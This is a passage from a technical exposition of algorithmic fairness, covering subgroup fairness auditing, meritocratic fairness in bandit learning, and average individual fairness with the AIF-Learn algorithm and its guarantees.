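A group rate is most informative about individuals when the group is small, but small groups have the least data. They also raise a legal problem. In *DeGraffenreid v General Motors*, five Black women sued over a seniority system that harmed Black women hired after 1970. The court refused to let them sue on behalf of Black women specifically, and the judge worried about a proliferation of protected classes, as Hsu, Huang and Juba (2024) recount in *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness*.

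The number of groups grows quickly with the number of attributes. If any combination of yes-or-no attributes can define a group, 20 attributes give $2^{20}$ groups, more than a million. Subgroup fairness, which Kearns and colleagues proposed in the same paper as the society of 400 example, covers all of them by applying a weaker constraint to smaller groups.

### A gap weighted by size

Take a family $\mathcal G$ of subgroups, where each $g\in\mathcal G$ is a rule that equals 1 for members and 0 for everyone else. A subgroup's weighted gap is its share of the population times the difference between its acceptance rate and the overall rate. A classifier $D$ satisfies the constraint if no weighted gap exceeds the tolerance $\gamma$:

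$$\Pr[g(x)=1]\cdot\big|\Pr[D(X)=1]-\Pr[D(X)=1\mid g(x)=1]\big|\le\gamma\quad\text{for every } g\in\mathcal G.$$

In the society of 400, the weighted gap is $0.5\times0=0$ for women and for black people, but $0.25\times0.5=0.125$ for black women.

The false positive version compares false positive rates, and it counts only members whose true label is negative when measuring a subgroup's share of the population. In both versions, the permitted difference is larger for smaller subgroups. With $\gamma=0.01$, the rate for a subgroup containing half the population may differ from the overall rate by up to 2 percentage points, and the rate for one containing a tenth may differ by up to 10 points. Subgroups that make up 1% of the population or less have no limit.

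Hsu and colleagues call the weighting a concession to statistics. An acceptance rate estimated from 30 people is unreliable, but multiplying it by a tiny share makes the error tiny as well. Kearns and colleagues prove that a sample of $m$ people gives the weighted gaps of all subgroups at once, to within roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{(d_{\mathcal H}+d_{\mathcal G})\log m}{m}}.$$

Here $d_{\mathcal H}$ and $d_{\mathcal G}$ are the VC dimensions of the hypothesis class and the family of subgroups. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of people that a family of rules can split in every possible way. Even an infinite family can have a small VC dimension. For example, linear threshold rules, which include a person if a weighted sum of their attributes exceeds a cutoff, have a VC dimension one larger than the number of attributes.

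The constraint is workable only if the family of subgroups is limited. Suppose a fixed rule wrongly accepts 50 of the 500 true negatives in a population of 1,000. Those 50 people form a subgroup with a false positive rate of 100%, compared with 10% overall, so their weighted gap is $0.05\times0.9=0.045$. The same problem arises with any fixed rule that accepts some true negatives and rejects others, however sensible the rule is. Kearns and colleagues compare this to overfitting. Someone therefore has to choose the protected attributes and the permitted ways of combining them before seeing who the classifier gets wrong.

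### Why checking is hard

A larger sample solves the statistical problem, but an auditor still has to find the subgroup with the largest weighted gap. Kearns and colleagues show that this is equivalent to agnostic learning, which means finding the rule in a class that best predicts a set of labels, with no assumption about where the labels came from.

The proof treats the classifier's decisions as the labels and each subgroup as a prediction of them. Suppose the classifier accepts half of all applicants. A subgroup makes up a share $a$ of the population and has an acceptance rate of $\tfrac12+\beta$. Someone who predicts "accepted" for every member and "rejected" for everyone else is right with probability

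$$a\big(\tfrac12+\beta\big)+\Big[\tfrac12-a\big(\tfrac12-\beta\big)\Big]=\tfrac12+2a\beta.$$

The first term counts the accepted members and the bracket counts the rejected non-members. The advantage over a coin toss is twice the weighted gap $a\beta$. If members do worse than average, the opposite prediction has the same advantage. In the society of 400, predicting acceptance for black men alone is right for 300 people, or 75%. That is 25 percentage points better than a coin toss, twice their weighted gap of 0.125. So an auditor who finds a badly treated subgroup has also found a good predictor of the decisions, and vice versa. For false positives, the same argument applies to the true negatives alone.

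Agnostic learning is hard in the worst case even for simple rules. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no algorithm can audit every population in polynomial time if the subgroups are defined by combinations of yes-or-no attributes or by linear thresholds. But because auditing is equivalent to agnostic learning, a heuristic that learns well on a particular data set can also audit it.

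Auditing subgroups can be hard even when the data is well behaved. Hsu and colleagues studied attributes with a Gaussian distribution and subgroups that lie on one side of a flat boundary. Their algorithm finds the largest weighted gap to within any fixed margin in polynomial time, provided every boundary passes through the centre of the data. If the boundary can lie anywhere, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a nontrivial audit, assuming that Learning With Errors is hard. Learning With Errors is a cryptographic problem in which the task is to distinguish noisy equations with a hidden solution from random numbers.

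*Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (Huang and Juba, 2026) extends the hardness result to boundaries through the centre. Under the same assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a margin of $1/(\log d)^{1/2+c}$ for any $c>0$, where $d$ is the number of attributes. This doesn't contradict the 2024 algorithm, whose margin stays fixed as attributes are added. But it leaves little room for improvement, since even a margin that shrinks this slowly can't be guaranteed in polynomial time.

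### An auditor instead of a list of dual weights

The method of Agarwal and colleagues updates a dual weight for every constraint in every round, which takes too long when there are millions of constraints. Kearns and colleagues keep the game between the learner and the dual player, but make the dual player an auditor that looks for the subgroup with the largest weighted gap and puts all the dual weight on it. Their method therefore never has to list every constraint.

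The search uses a second cost-sensitive oracle, which chooses among subgroups. Suppose the overall false positive rate is 20% and the current mixture accepts a particular defaulter with probability 0.9. With $n$ people in the data, including this defaulter raises a subgroup's weighted gap by $0.7/n$, while including a defaulter whom the mixture always rejects lowers it by $0.2/n$. The oracle searches for the subgroup with the highest total, and a second search with the signs reversed finds the subgroup whose rate is furthest below average. The auditor needs the protected attributes, the decisions and the true labels, but not the other information the classifier uses, which may be a lender's trade secret.

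Kearns and colleagues give two ways to play the game. In *follow the perturbed leader*, the learner adds random noise to everyone's penalties before choosing the classifier with the lowest total penalty. The noise keeps the learner from overreacting to the auditor's latest choice, and the algorithm provably comes within $\nu$ of the best error in a polynomial number of rounds. But the auditor must respond to the whole distribution of classifiers that the noise could produce, so each round draws many classifiers, with one oracle call for each. The proof uses $4\sqrt n\,\ln(2/\delta)/\nu^4$ rounds, where $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure. For 1,994 records and $\nu=\delta=0.05$, that is about 105 million rounds.

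In *fictitious play*, each player responds to the average of the other's past moves. The learner needs one oracle call per round, with no noise. Convergence is guaranteed only in the limit, with no useful bound on the number of rounds, but Kearns and colleagues used this version in their experiments.

### Communities and Crime

The first experiment used Communities and Crime, a set of 1,994 records of American communities. The task was to predict which communities were in the top 30% for violent crime, so a classifier that always predicts "lower crime" has an error of 30%. Of the 122 features, 18 counted as protected. They included the shares of different racial groups in the population and in the police force, and the average income of each group. Every linear threshold rule on these 18 features defined a subgroup.

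Most runs had roughly settled after 8,000 rounds. The results ranged from an error of about 12% with a weighted gap of 0.025 to an error of about 21% with no gap that the auditor could detect. Full equality therefore halved the classifier's advantage over always predicting "lower crime". Narrowing the gap without closing it raised error much less. A follow-up, *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018), reports reducing the weighted gap from 0.026 to below 0.005 while error rose from 12% to 16%. For a subgroup with a tenth of the weight, this means that the difference in false positive rates falls from 26 percentage points to below 5.

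The follow-up covered four data sets and also tested whether subgroup fairness is needed. For comparison, Kearns and colleagues ran a version of Agarwal and colleagues' algorithm that equalises false positive rates for one attribute at a time, then checked the resulting classifiers for unfairness to subgroups.

| Data | Records | Protected attributes | Error of always guessing the commoner label | Effect of single-attribute constraints on subgroup gaps |
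|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 | 18 | 30% | some reduction, much less than with subgroup constraints |
| Law School | 2,053 | 4 | 49% | nearly the same as with subgroup constraints |
| Adult | 2,021 | 3 | 50% | some reduction, much less than with subgroup constraints |
| Student | 396 | 5 | 47% | no consistent effect |

On the Student data, the subgroup algorithm reduced the detected gap to zero and added about two percentage points of error. The single-attribute algorithm got the gap no lower than 0.002 and added more than three points. Having few protected attributes does not explain why the problem is absent on Law School, because Adult has even fewer and the problem remains there. The problem illustrated by the black men and white women of the toy society therefore occurs in real data, though not in every data set.

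These figures depend on an auditor that could miss a larger gap, so the gap it finds is only a lower bound on the true one. Both oracles in the experiments were linear regressions, and Hsu and colleagues point out that this heuristic has no guarantee, even in principle.

Kearns and colleagues checked this on Communities and Crime with two protected attributes, the white and black shares of the population, so they could examine all 400 subgroups on a grid. At the start, 61% of the subgroups had a weighted gap above 0.02, and communities with many white and few black residents had the higher false positive rates. By round 7 the pattern had reversed, and by round 13 it had reversed again. The swings then shrank, and after about 1,300 rounds no subgroup on the grid had a weighted gap above 0.0028. This is good evidence that the heuristic works with two attributes, but an exhaustive check with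 18 is impractical.

The algorithm converged less reliably elsewhere. On Adult, it was still oscillating after about 180,000 rounds, although some of the classifiers it produced offered good compromises. All the results are for the training data, so they don't measure how well the equality carries over to new cases.

### A subgroup of one

A weighted gap of 0.005 still allows a difference of 50 percentage points for a subgroup with 1% of the weight. For a single person, the constraint becomes empty. One true negative among $n$ people has weight $1/n$, and their chance of a false positive can differ from the overall rate by at most 1, so

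$$\frac1n\,\big|\text{overall false positive rate}-\text{this person's rate}\big|\le\frac1n.$$

With $\gamma=0.005$, the constraint holds automatically for a single person in any population of 200 or more. Among the 1,994 communities, it has no effect on subgroups with nine or fewer true negatives.

Setting $\gamma$ below $1/n$ would restore the constraint formally but not in practice. The theorem controls the weighted gap, which one person hardly affects. In a sample of 10,000 people, one person's weight is 0.0001, while random variation in a weighted gap can easily be 0.01. The complexity of the family of single-person groups isn't the obstacle, since its VC dimension is 1.

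The alternative is to drop the weights. Joseph and colleagues' constraint, known as meritocratic fairness, does this, and Kearns and colleagues describe it as subgroup fairness for groups of one. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that a randomised classifier accepts a person with features $x$. Applied to yes-or-no labels, the constraint requires

$$p(x_i)=p_0\ \text{ for every true negative},\qquad p(x_i)=p_1\ \text{ for every true positive},\qquad p_0\le p_1.$$

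Every defaulter then has the same chance of getting a loan, and every repayer has the same, possibly higher, chance.

### How one matching pair forces a constant classifier

Suppose that two applicants both earn $40,000 and have a credit score of 620, and that the bank knows nothing else about them. One would repay and the other would default. The classifier sees the same features $x$ in both cases, so it must accept both with probability $p(x)$. The defaulter's chance must equal $p_0$ and the repayer's must equal $p_1$, so

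$$p_0=p(x)=p_1.$$

Every other defaulter also has probability $p_0$, and every other repayer has probability $p_1$. One matching pair therefore forces the bank to give all applicants the same chance of acceptance. If 8,000 of 10,000 applicants would repay, the most accurate option left is to accept everyone, which gives an error of 20%. The constraint prevents the bank from using any information it has about the other 9,998 people, however good.

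A tolerance helps only a little. If chances may differ by up to $\varepsilon$ within each class, every defaulter's and every repayer's chance must be within $\varepsilon$ of $p(x)$, so no repayer's chance can exceed any defaulter's by more than $2\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.05$, the bank could at best accept repayers with probability 1 and defaulters with probability 0.9, which would lower the error from 20% to 18%.

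More detailed records might remove every matching pair from the training data without solving the problem. If repayment depends partly on luck, such as whether someone later falls ill, applicants with the same features can still turn out differently. A flexible enough classifier could fit the training data perfectly and satisfy the constraint there, but still fail on new applicants.

One solution is to assume realizability, meaning that the features determine the true label and the hypothesis class contains a classifier that is always right. This classifier gives $p_0=0$ and $p_1=1$, so equalizing the rates does not reduce accuracy. A slightly weaker assumption can be enough. Suppose three rules reject every defaulter, but each also rejects a different one of the three repayers. Choosing among the rules at random gives each repayer a two-thirds chance of approval. But this still requires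 that no repayer has exactly the same features as a defaulter, which seems implausible for loans or criminal justice.

### Replacing the outcome with expected quality

Joseph and colleagues originally defined a person's merit as the expected reward from choosing them, given their features. The actual outcome may vary around it. If 80% of applicants with features $x$ repay, the two matching applicants both have a merit of 0.8, and the constraint requires only that the bank give them the same chance of a loan. The bank can give a higher chance to people with a merit of 0.9, so the matching pair no longer forces a constant classifier.

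But the guarantee of equal treatment now applies between people with equal predicted quality, and that prediction depends on how other people with the same features behave. Two people who would both default can have very different chances of getting a loan if their features differ, and a reliable borrower with a poor-looking file can do worse than a future defaulter with a good one. Joseph and colleagues' constraint is still strong, but it no longer equalises the false positive risk of all true negatives.

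It also requires an accurate link between features and quality, which the algorithm has to learn. Joseph, Kearns and colleagues (2016), in *Fair Algorithms for Infinite and Contextual Bandits*, assume that such a link exists, and for most of their results they assume that expected quality is a linear function of the features. They say that their definition does not correct for biased data or past inequities. If measured repayment reflects unequal treatment in the past, the algorithm will learn that measure of merit as it is.

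### What fairness costs while the algorithm is learning

In bandit problems, an algorithm must learn while repeatedly choosing among several options, and it sees the reward only for the one it picks. A bank might choose among applicants from $k$ groups and learn only whether the chosen applicant repays. Its regret is the reward it loses compared with always choosing the best applicant. Meritocratic fairness must hold in every round with high probability. A bank that already knew every applicant's merit could pick the best one without breaking this constraint, so all the lost reward comes from not knowing the applicants' merit.

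In the simplest version, each group has a fixed but unknown average reward. Joseph and colleagues' algorithm keeps a confidence interval for each average and chooses between two groups with equal probability as long as their intervals overlap. A chain of overlaps can also link groups whose own intervals don't overlap. For example, if the intervals for groups A, B and C are 0.30–0.50, 0.45–0.65 and 0.60–0.80, C is very likely better than A, but the algorithm can't yet favour C over B or B over A, so it has to choose all three with equal probability.

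The constraint increases the number of rounds before the average loss per round starts to become small from about $k$ to about $k^3$. For ten groups, ignoring constants, that is an increase from about 10 rounds to about 1,000. Joseph and colleagues prove that no fair algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case. In their hard example, the average rewards of neighbouring groups are either equal or about $1/(3k)$ apart. Telling such neighbours apart takes about $k^2$ observations of a group, and the algorithm must spread its choices over all $k$ groups in the meantime.

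When applicants also have features, the cost depends heavily on how those features determine merit.

| How merit depends on $d$ features | Cost of fairness |
|---|---|
| Linear, with a separate formula for each of $k$ groups | first algorithm useful after about $d^3k^6$ rounds, the later one after about $d^2k^4$ |
| A conjunction, where a person has merit only if they meet every condition on an unknown list | about $2^d$ rounds in the worst case, against total regret of about $k^2d$ without the constraint |

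With ten features and five groups, the linear case takes about 15.6 million and 62,500 rounds, again ignoring constants and logarithms. That is a big improvement, but still a lot of loans. For conjunctions, 30 features require about a billion rounds. An unconstrained algorithm can learn quickly by treating applicants as having no merit until there is enough evidence otherwise. But this is unfair to a good applicant whenever the algorithm favours an equally good one whose merit it can estimate more accurately. A fair algorithm may not do this, and some sequences of applicants leave it uncertain about almost every new one.

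The later paper by Joseph and colleagues removes the groups and lets a lender accept any number of the $k$ applicants in a round. Randomisation is then unnecessary. The algorithm accepts everyone who might plausibly be worth accepting, along with everyone linked to them by a chain of overlapping intervals. With high probability it never turns away an applicant whose expected reward is positive, but uncertainty leads the lender to make some bad loans. With infinitely many options, the losses can continue forever. If the options form a circle, for instance, every option has neighbours too similar to tell apart from it, so a chain links all of them. A fair algorithm must then choose at random in every round, however much data it collects.

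Joseph and colleagues considered allowing a few unfair rounds to make learning easier, but saw no clear way to do so without permitting discrimination against a correspondingly small population. Weighting subgroups by size has the same weakness. In their 2019 paper, Kearns and colleagues averaged each person's errors over many tasks instead of trying to equalise rates within a single task. This approach requires no assumption about how the true labels arise.

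## Equal error rates for each person across many tasks

Suppose the two applicants with identical files, one who would repay and one who would default, face ten tasks instead of one, and their true labels agree on eight. A classifier that can't tell them apart can still be right about both on those eight. On each of the other two tasks it has to be wrong about one of them, but it can be wrong about the first applicant on one task and the second on the other. Each then has an error rate of 10%, whereas on the loan decision alone their rates could be equal only at 50%.

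In 2019 Kearns and colleagues turned this kind of averaging into a constraint called average individual fairness. A reviewer of their paper thought the constraint was closer to group fairness with "group sizes of one" than to the metric fairness of Dwork and colleagues.

Averaging over repeated decisions is a slightly older idea. Only one person can be at the top of a list of search results, so two equally relevant people can't get equal attention from a single ranking. *Equity of Attention* (2018) therefore requires the total attention each person receives over a sequence of rankings to be proportional to their total relevance.

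### Who faces many tasks

Kearns and colleagues gave two examples, targeted adverts and school applications. New York has more than 700 programmes at over 400 high schools, and NYC Public Schools' *High School* page recommends that pupils apply to at least twelve, which was the maximum until 2024. When the city removed the limit, Chalkbeat's *NYC middle and high school admissions are changing* (2024) reported that nearly 71,000 pupils had applied in the previous cycle and that about 38% of applicants in recent years had used all twelve places.

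In school admissions, each programme would be a task, and the true label would be whether a pupil is suited to it. Average individual fairness fits this setting imperfectly because it averages everyone's errors over the same tasks, while pupils choose their own lists. Most pupils also get only one offer, so a wrong rejection by their tenth choice often makes no difference to them. Nobody observes how a pupil would have done at the schools they didn't attend, so most of the true labels are guesses. The definition fits advertising better because each user sees many adverts and chooses none of them, though a wrong decision about an advert usually matters much less.

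### The definition

The definition starts from two unknown distributions, $P$ over people and $Q$ over tasks. A task $f$ gives each person $x$ a true label $f(x)$, which is 0 or 1. A mapping $\psi$ (psi) assigns a randomised classifier $\psi_f$ to every task. The individual error rate of person $x$ is

$$e(x;\psi)=\mathbb E_{f\sim Q}\Big[\Pr_{h\sim\psi_f}\big[h(x)\neq f(x)\big]\Big].$$

A person's error rate is the probability that a classifier $h$ predicts their label incorrectly when a task is drawn from $Q$ and $h$ is drawn from the distribution that $\psi$ assigns to that task. The overall error is the average of these rates over $P$.

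A mapping satisfies $(\alpha,\beta)$-average individual fairness if there is a number $\gamma$ for which

$$\Pr_{x\sim P}\big[\,|e(x;\psi)-\gamma|>\alpha\,\big]\le\beta.$$

This means that for some common rate $\gamma$, at most a share $\beta$ of people have an error rate more than $\alpha$ away from $\gamma$. (The tolerance here is $\alpha$, not $\gamma$ as in subgroup fairness.) With $\gamma=0.2$, $\alpha=0.05$ and $\beta=0.01$, at least 99% of people have error rates between 15% and 25%.

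The definition allows error rates up to $\alpha$ above or below $\gamma$, so two people's rates may differ by as much as $2\alpha$. It does not limit the error rates of the exempt share $\beta$. Among 71,000 pupils, $\beta=0.01$ means that up to 710 could be misclassified on every task.

The definition avoids the strong assumptions about true labels that meritocratic fairness requires, but someone has to choose $Q$. If $Q$ reflects how often each task occurs, wrongly withholding a job advert counts no more than wrongly withholding a shampoo advert.

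### Counting only false positives

Some errors harm people and others don't, so Kearns and colleagues also define the constraint for false positives. A person's individual false positive rate is

$$\Pr_{f\sim Q,\;h\sim\psi_f}\big[h(x)=1\mid f(x)=0\big],$$

and the constraint again requires that nearly everyone's rate be within $\alpha$ of a common $\gamma$. Now the average covers only the tasks on which that person's true label is negative, and their number varies from person to person.

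Suppose a classifier labels two people on each of 20 tasks, and its only errors are two false positives for each person. Both people have an error rate of 10%. If the first is truly negative on ten of the tasks and the second on only four, their false positive rates are 20% and 50%.

Because the denominator changes, the algorithm must also estimate how often each person is truly negative. One false positive raises the rate ten times as much for someone who is negative on a tenth of the tasks as for someone who is negative on all of them. The first person's rate is also harder to estimate, because few tasks count toward it.

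Rejecting everyone on every task always satisfies the false positive version, with $\gamma=0$. If only 10% of labels are positive, this gives an overall error of only 10%. For school places, the false negative version makes more sense because it protects qualified pupils whom a school wrongly turns away. Accepting everyone satisfies the false negative version.

### Two constraints for each person

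The training data contain $n$ people and $m$ tasks, with a true label for every person on every task. The unknowns are $m$ probability distributions $p_1,\dots,p_m$ over the hypothesis class, one for each task. Person $i$'s error rate on the training tasks is

$$e_i(p)=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m\sum_{h\in\mathcal H}p_j(h)\,\mathbf 1\big[h(x_i)\neq f_j(x_i)\big],$$

where $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ equals 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. This is linear in the probabilities, for the same reason that group rates are, so the search for the most accurate fair solution is a linear program:

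$$\begin{aligned}
\min_{p,\,\gamma}\quad &\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n e_i(p)\\
\text{subject to}\quad & e_i(p)-\gamma\le\alpha,\qquad \gamma-e_i(p)\le\alpha\qquad\text{for } i=1,\dots,n,\\
& p_1,\dots,p_m \text{ are probability distributions},\quad 0\le\gamma\le1.
\end{aligned}$$

Each person has two fairness constraints, which makes 400 for 200 people, and no share $\beta$ is exempt. Kearns and colleagues double the tolerance to $2\alpha$ for training so that chance variation in the sample is unlikely to rule out the solution they are looking for.

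The common error rate $\gamma$ is a variable in the program, so nobody has to know in advance what rate is achievable. If it were fixed at 5%, there might be no solution. With $\gamma$ free, a solution always exists if the class contains a classifier that accepts everyone and another that rejects everyone. Choosing between the two with a fair coin on every task is useless for prediction, but it gives each person an error rate of exactly one half, whatever the true labels are, so $\gamma=0.5$ satisfies all $2n$ constraints even at $\alpha=0$.

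### A, B and C

Three people, A, B and C, are classified in many tasks. For each task, the class contains two classifiers. Classifier 1 is wrong only about C, and classifier 2 is wrong only about A and B. If $q$ is the probability of using classifier 1, A and B each have an error rate of $1-q$, C has an error rate of $q$, and the overall error rate is $(2-q)/3$.

| | No constraint | $\alpha=0.1$ | Exact equality |
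|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of classifier 1 | 100% | 60% | 50% |
| A's error rate | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| B's error rate | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| C's error rate | 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Overall error | 0.333 | 0.467 | 0.500 |

Without the constraint, the most accurate choice is to use classifier 1 every time, which always misclassifies C. Exact equality requires using both classifiers equally often. Because they disagree about all three people, each person's error rate is then 0.5, the same as tossing a coin. With $\alpha=0.1$, C's rate may exceed the others' by 0.2, which allows $q=0.6$ and $\gamma=0.5$. Overall error is $0.5-\alpha/3$, so this tolerance reduces it only to about 0.47, and returning to the unconstrained error of one third requires $\alpha=0.5$.

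Leaving $\gamma$ free makes a small difference here. In the demographic parity rows, each group's rate must match the overall rate. If $\gamma$ likewise had to equal the overall error, C would be further from the overall error than A and B are. Classifier 1 could then have a probability of only 57.5%, and the overall error would be 0.475.

Equalizing error rates reduces accuracy so much in this example because the best classifier is wrong about the same person on every task. Suppose instead that the best classifier is wrong only about A on a third of the tasks, only about B on another third, and only about C on the rest. Using it on every task gives each person an error rate of one third, so it satisfies the constraint with no loss of accuracy.

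### The same average, with different luck

A decision-maker can produce a mix of 60% and 40% in several ways. Over ten tasks, they could use classifier 1 on six chosen tasks and classifier 2 on the other four, without randomness, so that C is wronged exactly six times. They could also make a separate random draw for each task, which gives C a $0.6^{10}$ chance, about 0.6%, of being wronged on all ten. Or they could make one draw for all ten tasks, which gives C a 60% chance of being wronged on all ten. C's individual error rate is 0.6 in all three cases.

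For someone looking for a job or a loan, being turned down everywhere can be far worse than being turned down often. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, call it a systemic failure when every decision-maker fails the same person. They divide the observed rate of systemic failure by the rate expected if the decision-makers' failures were independent. For example, if three employers each wrongly reject 10% of applicants, independent errors would lead all three to wrongly reject 0.1% of applicants. If all three wrongly reject the same people, the rate is 10% and the ratio is 100. In experiments on three fairness data sets, sharing training data reliably increased this ratio, and the effect was generally larger for individuals than for racial groups. Results were mixed when the systems shared a foundation model, a large model that developers adapt to many tasks.

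Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, bound the chance that $k$ firms using classifiers to make the same kind of offer are all wrong about a given person. If a classifier errs on that person with probability $q$ and each firm trains on its own independent sample, the chance is $q^k$. If the firms share a single sample, Cohen and colleagues prove a bound of $(2q+\sqrt\rho)^k$ for learning algorithms that, once their random seed is fixed, rarely change their prediction about a person from one sample to another. Here $\rho$ is the chance that two samples lead to different predictions, and the bound holds for all but a fraction $\sqrt\rho$ of samples. For $q=0.1$, $\rho=0.01$ and five firms, the bound is about 0.2%.

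That guarantee holds only when $q$ is below one half, so it couldn't help someone in C's position, and it doesn't compare one person's risk with another's. It also can't make up for missing data. If the shared sample contains nobody from a small qualified group, all $k$ classifiers may reject its members, no matter how many random seeds the firms try.

### One weight per person

The linear program has a separate set of unknowns for each task, even for A, B and C, and with real data it is far too large to write down. Kearns and colleagues solve it with the algorithm AIF-Learn, which adapts the game between a learner and a dual player that Agarwal and colleagues used for group rates.

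Each person has two dual weights, $\lambda_i^+$ for a rate that is too high and $\lambda_i^-$ for one that is too low. Only their difference, $w_i=\lambda_i^+-\lambda_i^-$, affects the choice of classifiers, as the Lagrangian shows:

$$L=\sum_{i=1}^n\Big(\frac1n+w_i\Big)e_i(p)\;-\;\gamma\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\;-\;2\alpha\sum_{i=1}^n\big(\lambda_i^++\lambda_i^-\big).$$

An error about person $i$ adds $1/n+w_i$ to the learner's loss on every task, up to the common factor $1/m$. So once the weights are set, the learner can find the best classifier for each task separately. A person's errors on other tasks affect this choice only through their weight $w_i$.

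In the example, all the weights start at zero and every error carries a penalty of $1/3$, so classifier 1 has the lower total penalty and C is always misclassified. C's weight then rises while the other two fall. At the equilibrium, $w_C=1/6$ and $w_A=w_B=-1/12$, which makes the penalty $1/2$ for an error about C and $1/4$ for an error about A or B. Both classifiers now have a total penalty of $1/2$, so either one is optimal for the learner. If A's weight fell below $-1/3$, the penalty for an error about A would be negative, and misclassifying A would lower the total.

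AIF-Learn runs for a number of rounds $T$ fixed in advance. Each round has four steps.

1. The dual player converts $2n$ running scores into dual weights, using the same exponential rule as in the 2018 algorithm, with a cap $B$ on their sum. Subtracting each person's two dual weights gives $w_1,\dots,w_n$.
2. The learner calls the cost-sensitive oracle once for each task, with a cost of $1/n+w_i$ for an error about person $i$. It also sets $\gamma$ to 1 if the weights add up to more than zero, and to 0 otherwise.
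3. The dual player measures everyone's error rate on a fresh batch of tasks. A score rises in proportion to the amount by which its constraint exceeds the tolerance, or falls if the constraint holds with room to spare.
4. The algorithm stores the weights.

At the end, the randomised classifier for a task puts probability $1/T$ on each of the $T$ classifiers the oracle returned for it. The common rate is the average of the zeros and ones the learner chose for $\gamma$. In the example with a final tolerance of 0.1, play settles into using classifier 1 in about six rounds out of ten, with $\gamma$ equal to 1 in about half of them.

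The third step uses fresh batches because the current weights depend on the earlier batches, and error rates on those earlier tasks could look more equal than they would on others. A new batch has not influenced the weights, so it is a fair sample of how they perform.

### From stored weights to a new task

Suppose a new advertiser arrives after training. The linear program has no distribution for this task, and solving it again with the new task included would change the classifiers for the old tasks too. Kearns and colleagues avoid this by using the stored weights to define $\psi$. Given a new task $f$, the procedure labels the training people according to $f$ and, for each of the $T$ stored rounds, uses the oracle to find the classifier with the lowest cost at that round's weights. The randomised classifier $\psi_f$ is the uniform mixture of these $T$ classifiers. On a training task, this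 gives the same mixture as before.

Suppose that on a new task for A, B and C, the choice is between a classifier that is wrong only about A and one that is wrong only about C. At the equilibrium weights, the first has a weighted error of $1/4$ and the second $1/2$, so the mixture will mostly use the first. The weights thus make up for some of C's poor results on the old tasks. People outside the training data have no weights of their own, and the resulting classifier classifies them by their features.

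Drawing one classifier from the mapping $\psi_f$ only requires picking a stored round at random and calling the oracle once, but calculating a person's exact chance of acceptance takes all $T$ calls.

The labels are a bigger obstacle. A reviewer of the paper by Kearns and colleagues pointed out that each new task needs new true labels for the same people as in the original training data, and said the paper hadn't made this limitation clear enough. A school starting a new programme would have to assess every pupil in the training data, including those with no interest in attending. This would be much easier for a website that can keep showing things to the same panel of users.

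### The in-sample theorem

For a chosen precision $\nu$, the prescribed settings are

$$B=\frac{1+2\nu}{\alpha},\qquad \eta=\frac{\nu}{4(1+2\alpha)^2B},\qquad T=\frac{16B^2(1+2\alpha)^2\log(2n+1)}{\nu^2},$$

where $\eta$ is the step size for the scores. The factor $1+2\alpha$ is the most by which any person's rate can miss a constraint in either direction.

The theorem assumes that the oracle always finds the true minimum and that the batches are large enough. Then, on the training data, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the output's overall error is at most $2\nu$ above that of the best solution to the linear program with tolerance $2\alpha$, and every person's error rate is within $3\alpha$ of the common rate. The extra $\alpha$ comes from the cap on the dual weights, which lets a constraint exceed its tolerance by up to $(1+2\nu)/B$. These settings make that amount equal to $\alpha$.

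For $n=200$, $\alpha=0.1$ and $\nu=0.05$, the cap is $B=11$ and the number of rounds is

$$T=\frac{16\times11^2\times1.2^2\times\log 401}{0.05^2}\approx 6.7\text{ million}.$$

Each round calls the oracle once per task, so 50 tasks would take more than 300 million calls. The stored weights alone come to about 1.3 billion numbers. The number of rounds grows slowly with the number of people. Going from 200 people to 20,000 would raise it to about 11.8 million, although each call would take longer.

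The batch sizes are even harder to meet, since each batch needs on the order of $\log(nT/\delta)/(\alpha^2\nu^2)$ tasks. Ignoring the constant factor, and with $\delta=0.05$, that is about 960,000 tasks per round, or more than six trillion fresh tasks in all. No advertiser or school system has that many, so anyone running the algorithm has to reuse tasks and stop much sooner than the theorem requires.

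Even at these settings, the worst-case guarantee is loose. Each person's error rate can differ from the common rate by up to $3\alpha=0.3$, so one person could have an error rate of 10% and another 70%. The overall error may also be 10 percentage points above the best possible. To guarantee that no two people's rates differ by more than 10 percentage points, $\alpha$ would have to be $1/60$, which would raise the prescribed number of rounds to about 178 million.

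## Whether equal individual rates hold for new people, new tasks and real systems

Suppose a website has equalised error rates for a panel of 200 users on 50 adverts. The in-sample bound of $3\alpha$ does not cover users outside the panel or next month's new adverts, so Kearns and colleagues prove one theorem for new people, one for new tasks and one for both together. All three assume that the new cases come from the same distributions, $P$ and $Q$, as the training data, which means they would not cover an unusual new kind of advertiser.

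### What the theorems guarantee

For new people facing the training tasks, the number of people in the training data must satisfy

$$n\ \ge\ \frac{1}{\alpha^2\beta^2}\;\tilde O\!\left(d_{\mathcal H}\,m+\log\frac{1}{\nu^2\delta}\right).$$

Here $m$ counts the training tasks, and $d_{\mathcal H}$ is the VC dimension of the hypothesis class. For the training people facing new tasks, the number of tasks must satisfy

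$$m\ \ge\ \tilde O\!\left(\frac{\log(n)\,\log(n/\delta)}{\nu^4\alpha^4}\right).$$

The combined theorem requires both. Each extension loosens the guarantee a little.

| People | Tasks | Largest distance from the common rate | Share of people exempt | Probability that the guarantee fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Training | $3\alpha$ | none | $\delta$ |
| New | Training | $5\alpha$ | $\beta$ | $5\delta$ |
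| Training | New | $4\alpha$ | none | $6\delta$ |
| New | New | $6\alpha$ | $2\beta$ | $12\delta$ |

In the last row, the mapping satisfies $(6\alpha,2\beta)$-average individual fairness. With $\alpha=0.01$, $\beta=0.02$ and a common rate of 20%, at least 96% of the whole population have error rates between 14% and 26%, averaged over every task that might arise. The overall error is also close to that of the best mapping that keeps everyone within $\alpha$ of a common rate, with an excess of order $\nu+\alpha\beta$.

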